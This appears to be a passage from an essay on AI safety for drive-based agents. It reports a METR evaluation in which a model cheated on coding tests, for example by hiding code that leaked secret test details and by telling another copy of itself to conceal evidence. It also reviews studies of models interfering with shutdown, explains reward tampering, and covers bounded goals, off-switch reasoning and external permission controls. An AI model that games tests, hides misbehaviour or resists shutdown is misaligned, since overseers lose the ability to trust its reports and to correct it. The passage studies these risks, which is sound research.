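Current language models sometimes pass a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating on software tasks more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

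The cheating was common enough to spoil the measurement. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
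| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It also notes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The results show that a highly capable system may look for ways around a measure when it can access the system that produces it. An agent with drives may do the same if it can access the sleep record or the program that counts finished sections. But GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't regulate any homeostatic variables, and METR didn't test whether a target range or a social drive would have made it cheat less. An agent that only needed to bring a reading into range might have less reason to search for exploits than one trying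 to get the highest possible score, or it might use the first exploit it found and stop searching.

Byrnes doubts that the behaviour of language models is a good guide to how an agent with built-in drives would behave. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which also makes them more likely to follow instructions sensibly. An agent that learned mainly from its own drives would lack that advantage. If he is right, good behaviour by today's assistants is weak evidence that drives are safe, and such an agent may cheat more than they do.

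METR's post also says it was reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But the reported incidents included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If bad behaviour disappeared from tests after a developer revised an agent's drives, the developer would likewise not know whether the agent had improved or had learned to hide it.

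### Reasons to resist shutdown

An agent that regulates its own energy or memory has a direct reason to stay switched on if being off counts as a deficit. Other agents can have an indirect reason. For example, an agent that wants the applicant to be well rested next month may calculate that she will sleep worse without its help, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Tampering with its reward can give an agent a further reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau considered a version of their reward seeker whose environment could change its code. Once such an agent has set the delusion box to give it the maximum reward, only a change to its code can lower that reward. In their simplified case, it then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. An assistant that had faked the applicant's sleep record would have nothing left to do for her, but it would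 still have a reason to stop her from repairing its code.

According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues used questionnaires in 2023 and found that larger language models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. In 2026, researchers gave leading models tools and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish a task.

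A model that interferes with its own shutdown looks like it is protecting itself, but it may only be trying to finish its assigned work. If a person tells it to finish ten problems and then orders a shutdown after the fifth, it can't follow both instructions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether a model still interferes when it has no unfinished task, or when its instructions clearly say that the shutdown takes priority. Even if the unfinished task fully explains the interference, the operator still has a problem, because an operator is most likely to want to stop an agent while it is in the middle of a task.

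Another explanation is imitation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer, more elaborate prompts increased the amount of self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them. It interprets the language as an echo of human writing, in which people faced with death plead, bargain and express fear. This account of what the models wrote is plausible, and the effect of the prompts supports it. It would be less reassuring for a model with tools, because imitating characters in stories could still lead the model to disable its off switch.

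In 2026, Potter and colleagues studied cases in which models acted to preserve another model, which a drive for the model's own survival wouldn't easily explain. In the Qwen study, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and the paper warns that choosing "keep" doesn't show that the model has a motive to survive. None of these tests involved an agent with homeostatic needs, so they show how language models sometimes behave but not what a survival drive would add.

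### Limiting the motive to survive

Bounded goals of the kind Pihlakas recommends could weaken an agent's reasons to resist shutdown. An agent that tries to maximise the applicant's sleep can always gain from another day of operation, but an agent with a target gains nothing from staying on if it expects her to sleep well without it. If it expects her to fall 2 hours short, shutdown would raise the drive from 0 to 4, and a penalty of 5 for touching the off switch would outweigh that. But the penalty would also have to apply to hidden interference, and since drive has no upper limit, a large enough expected deficit would still outweigh the penalty.

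The result also depends on whether the reward function covers the time after shutdown. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the end of a run had no penalty of its own. An agent with that kind of reward would be indifferent to shutdown if it expected every variable to stay in range. If it expected the applicant's week to get steadily worse, it would have a reason to prefer shutdown, which would prevent further negative rewards. A designer who wanted the agent neither to resist shutdown nor to seek it would have to choose carefully how the reward function treats the time after shutdown.

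Byrnes argues that preferences about the distant future give an agent a reason to protect itself, because efforts to survive take time to help it get what it wants. An agent that cared only about submitting the form on Friday would have little reason to keep itself running after that. Byrnes doesn't think designers can avoid such preferences altogether, since an agent that wants nothing for the future won't get much done. But he points out that people combine them with other preferences, such as wanting to act honestly now, and have still built science and a global economy. He thinks finding the right combination for an AI is an unsolved problem.

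The designer could also leave out a survival drive and give the agent only a drive for the operator's welfare. Kiefer lends this some support by arguing that even real agency isn't fundamentally a drive to preserve a narrow self at any cost. Researchers who tie an agent's needs to its operator's might object that an agent with no needs of its own can't care about the operator. Even if it can, it may conclude that the operator needs it and resist shutdown for her sake.

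As in the off-switch game, that conclusion is less likely if the agent is unsure what is good for her and treats her decision as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its help is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it does her harm worth −10. Staying on is then worth 8 on average. Suppose she then reaches for the off switch, which she would do 80% of the time if the agent were harming her and 5% of the time if it were helping. The probability that it is harming her rises to 64%, and the average value of staying on falls to −2.8, so an agent that wanted what was good for her would let her switch it off.

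But if the agent's drive is to keep her recorded sleep near eight hours, the agent learns nothing about the drive from her decision and has no reason to defer. Inferring preferences has an advantage over fixed drives here, because it treats every measurement as evidence of what she prefers. A designer could combine the two along the lines Sarma and Hay propose, using drives as a first guess and correcting it from her behaviour. The correction would have to cover the drives themselves, including any drive to stay switched on.

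Shkolnikov would also keep some controls out of the agent's reach, whatever its drives. Separate, fixed software would decide what it may do, and the agent couldn't increase its own permissions, create passwords or erase the record of its actions. The agent could prepare the grant application, but the software would submit it only after the applicant approved. Copying needs the same kind of control, because switching off one copy of an agent doesn't stop another. If the applicant closed the program on her laptop, a copy with her password could keep contacting the funder from a university server.
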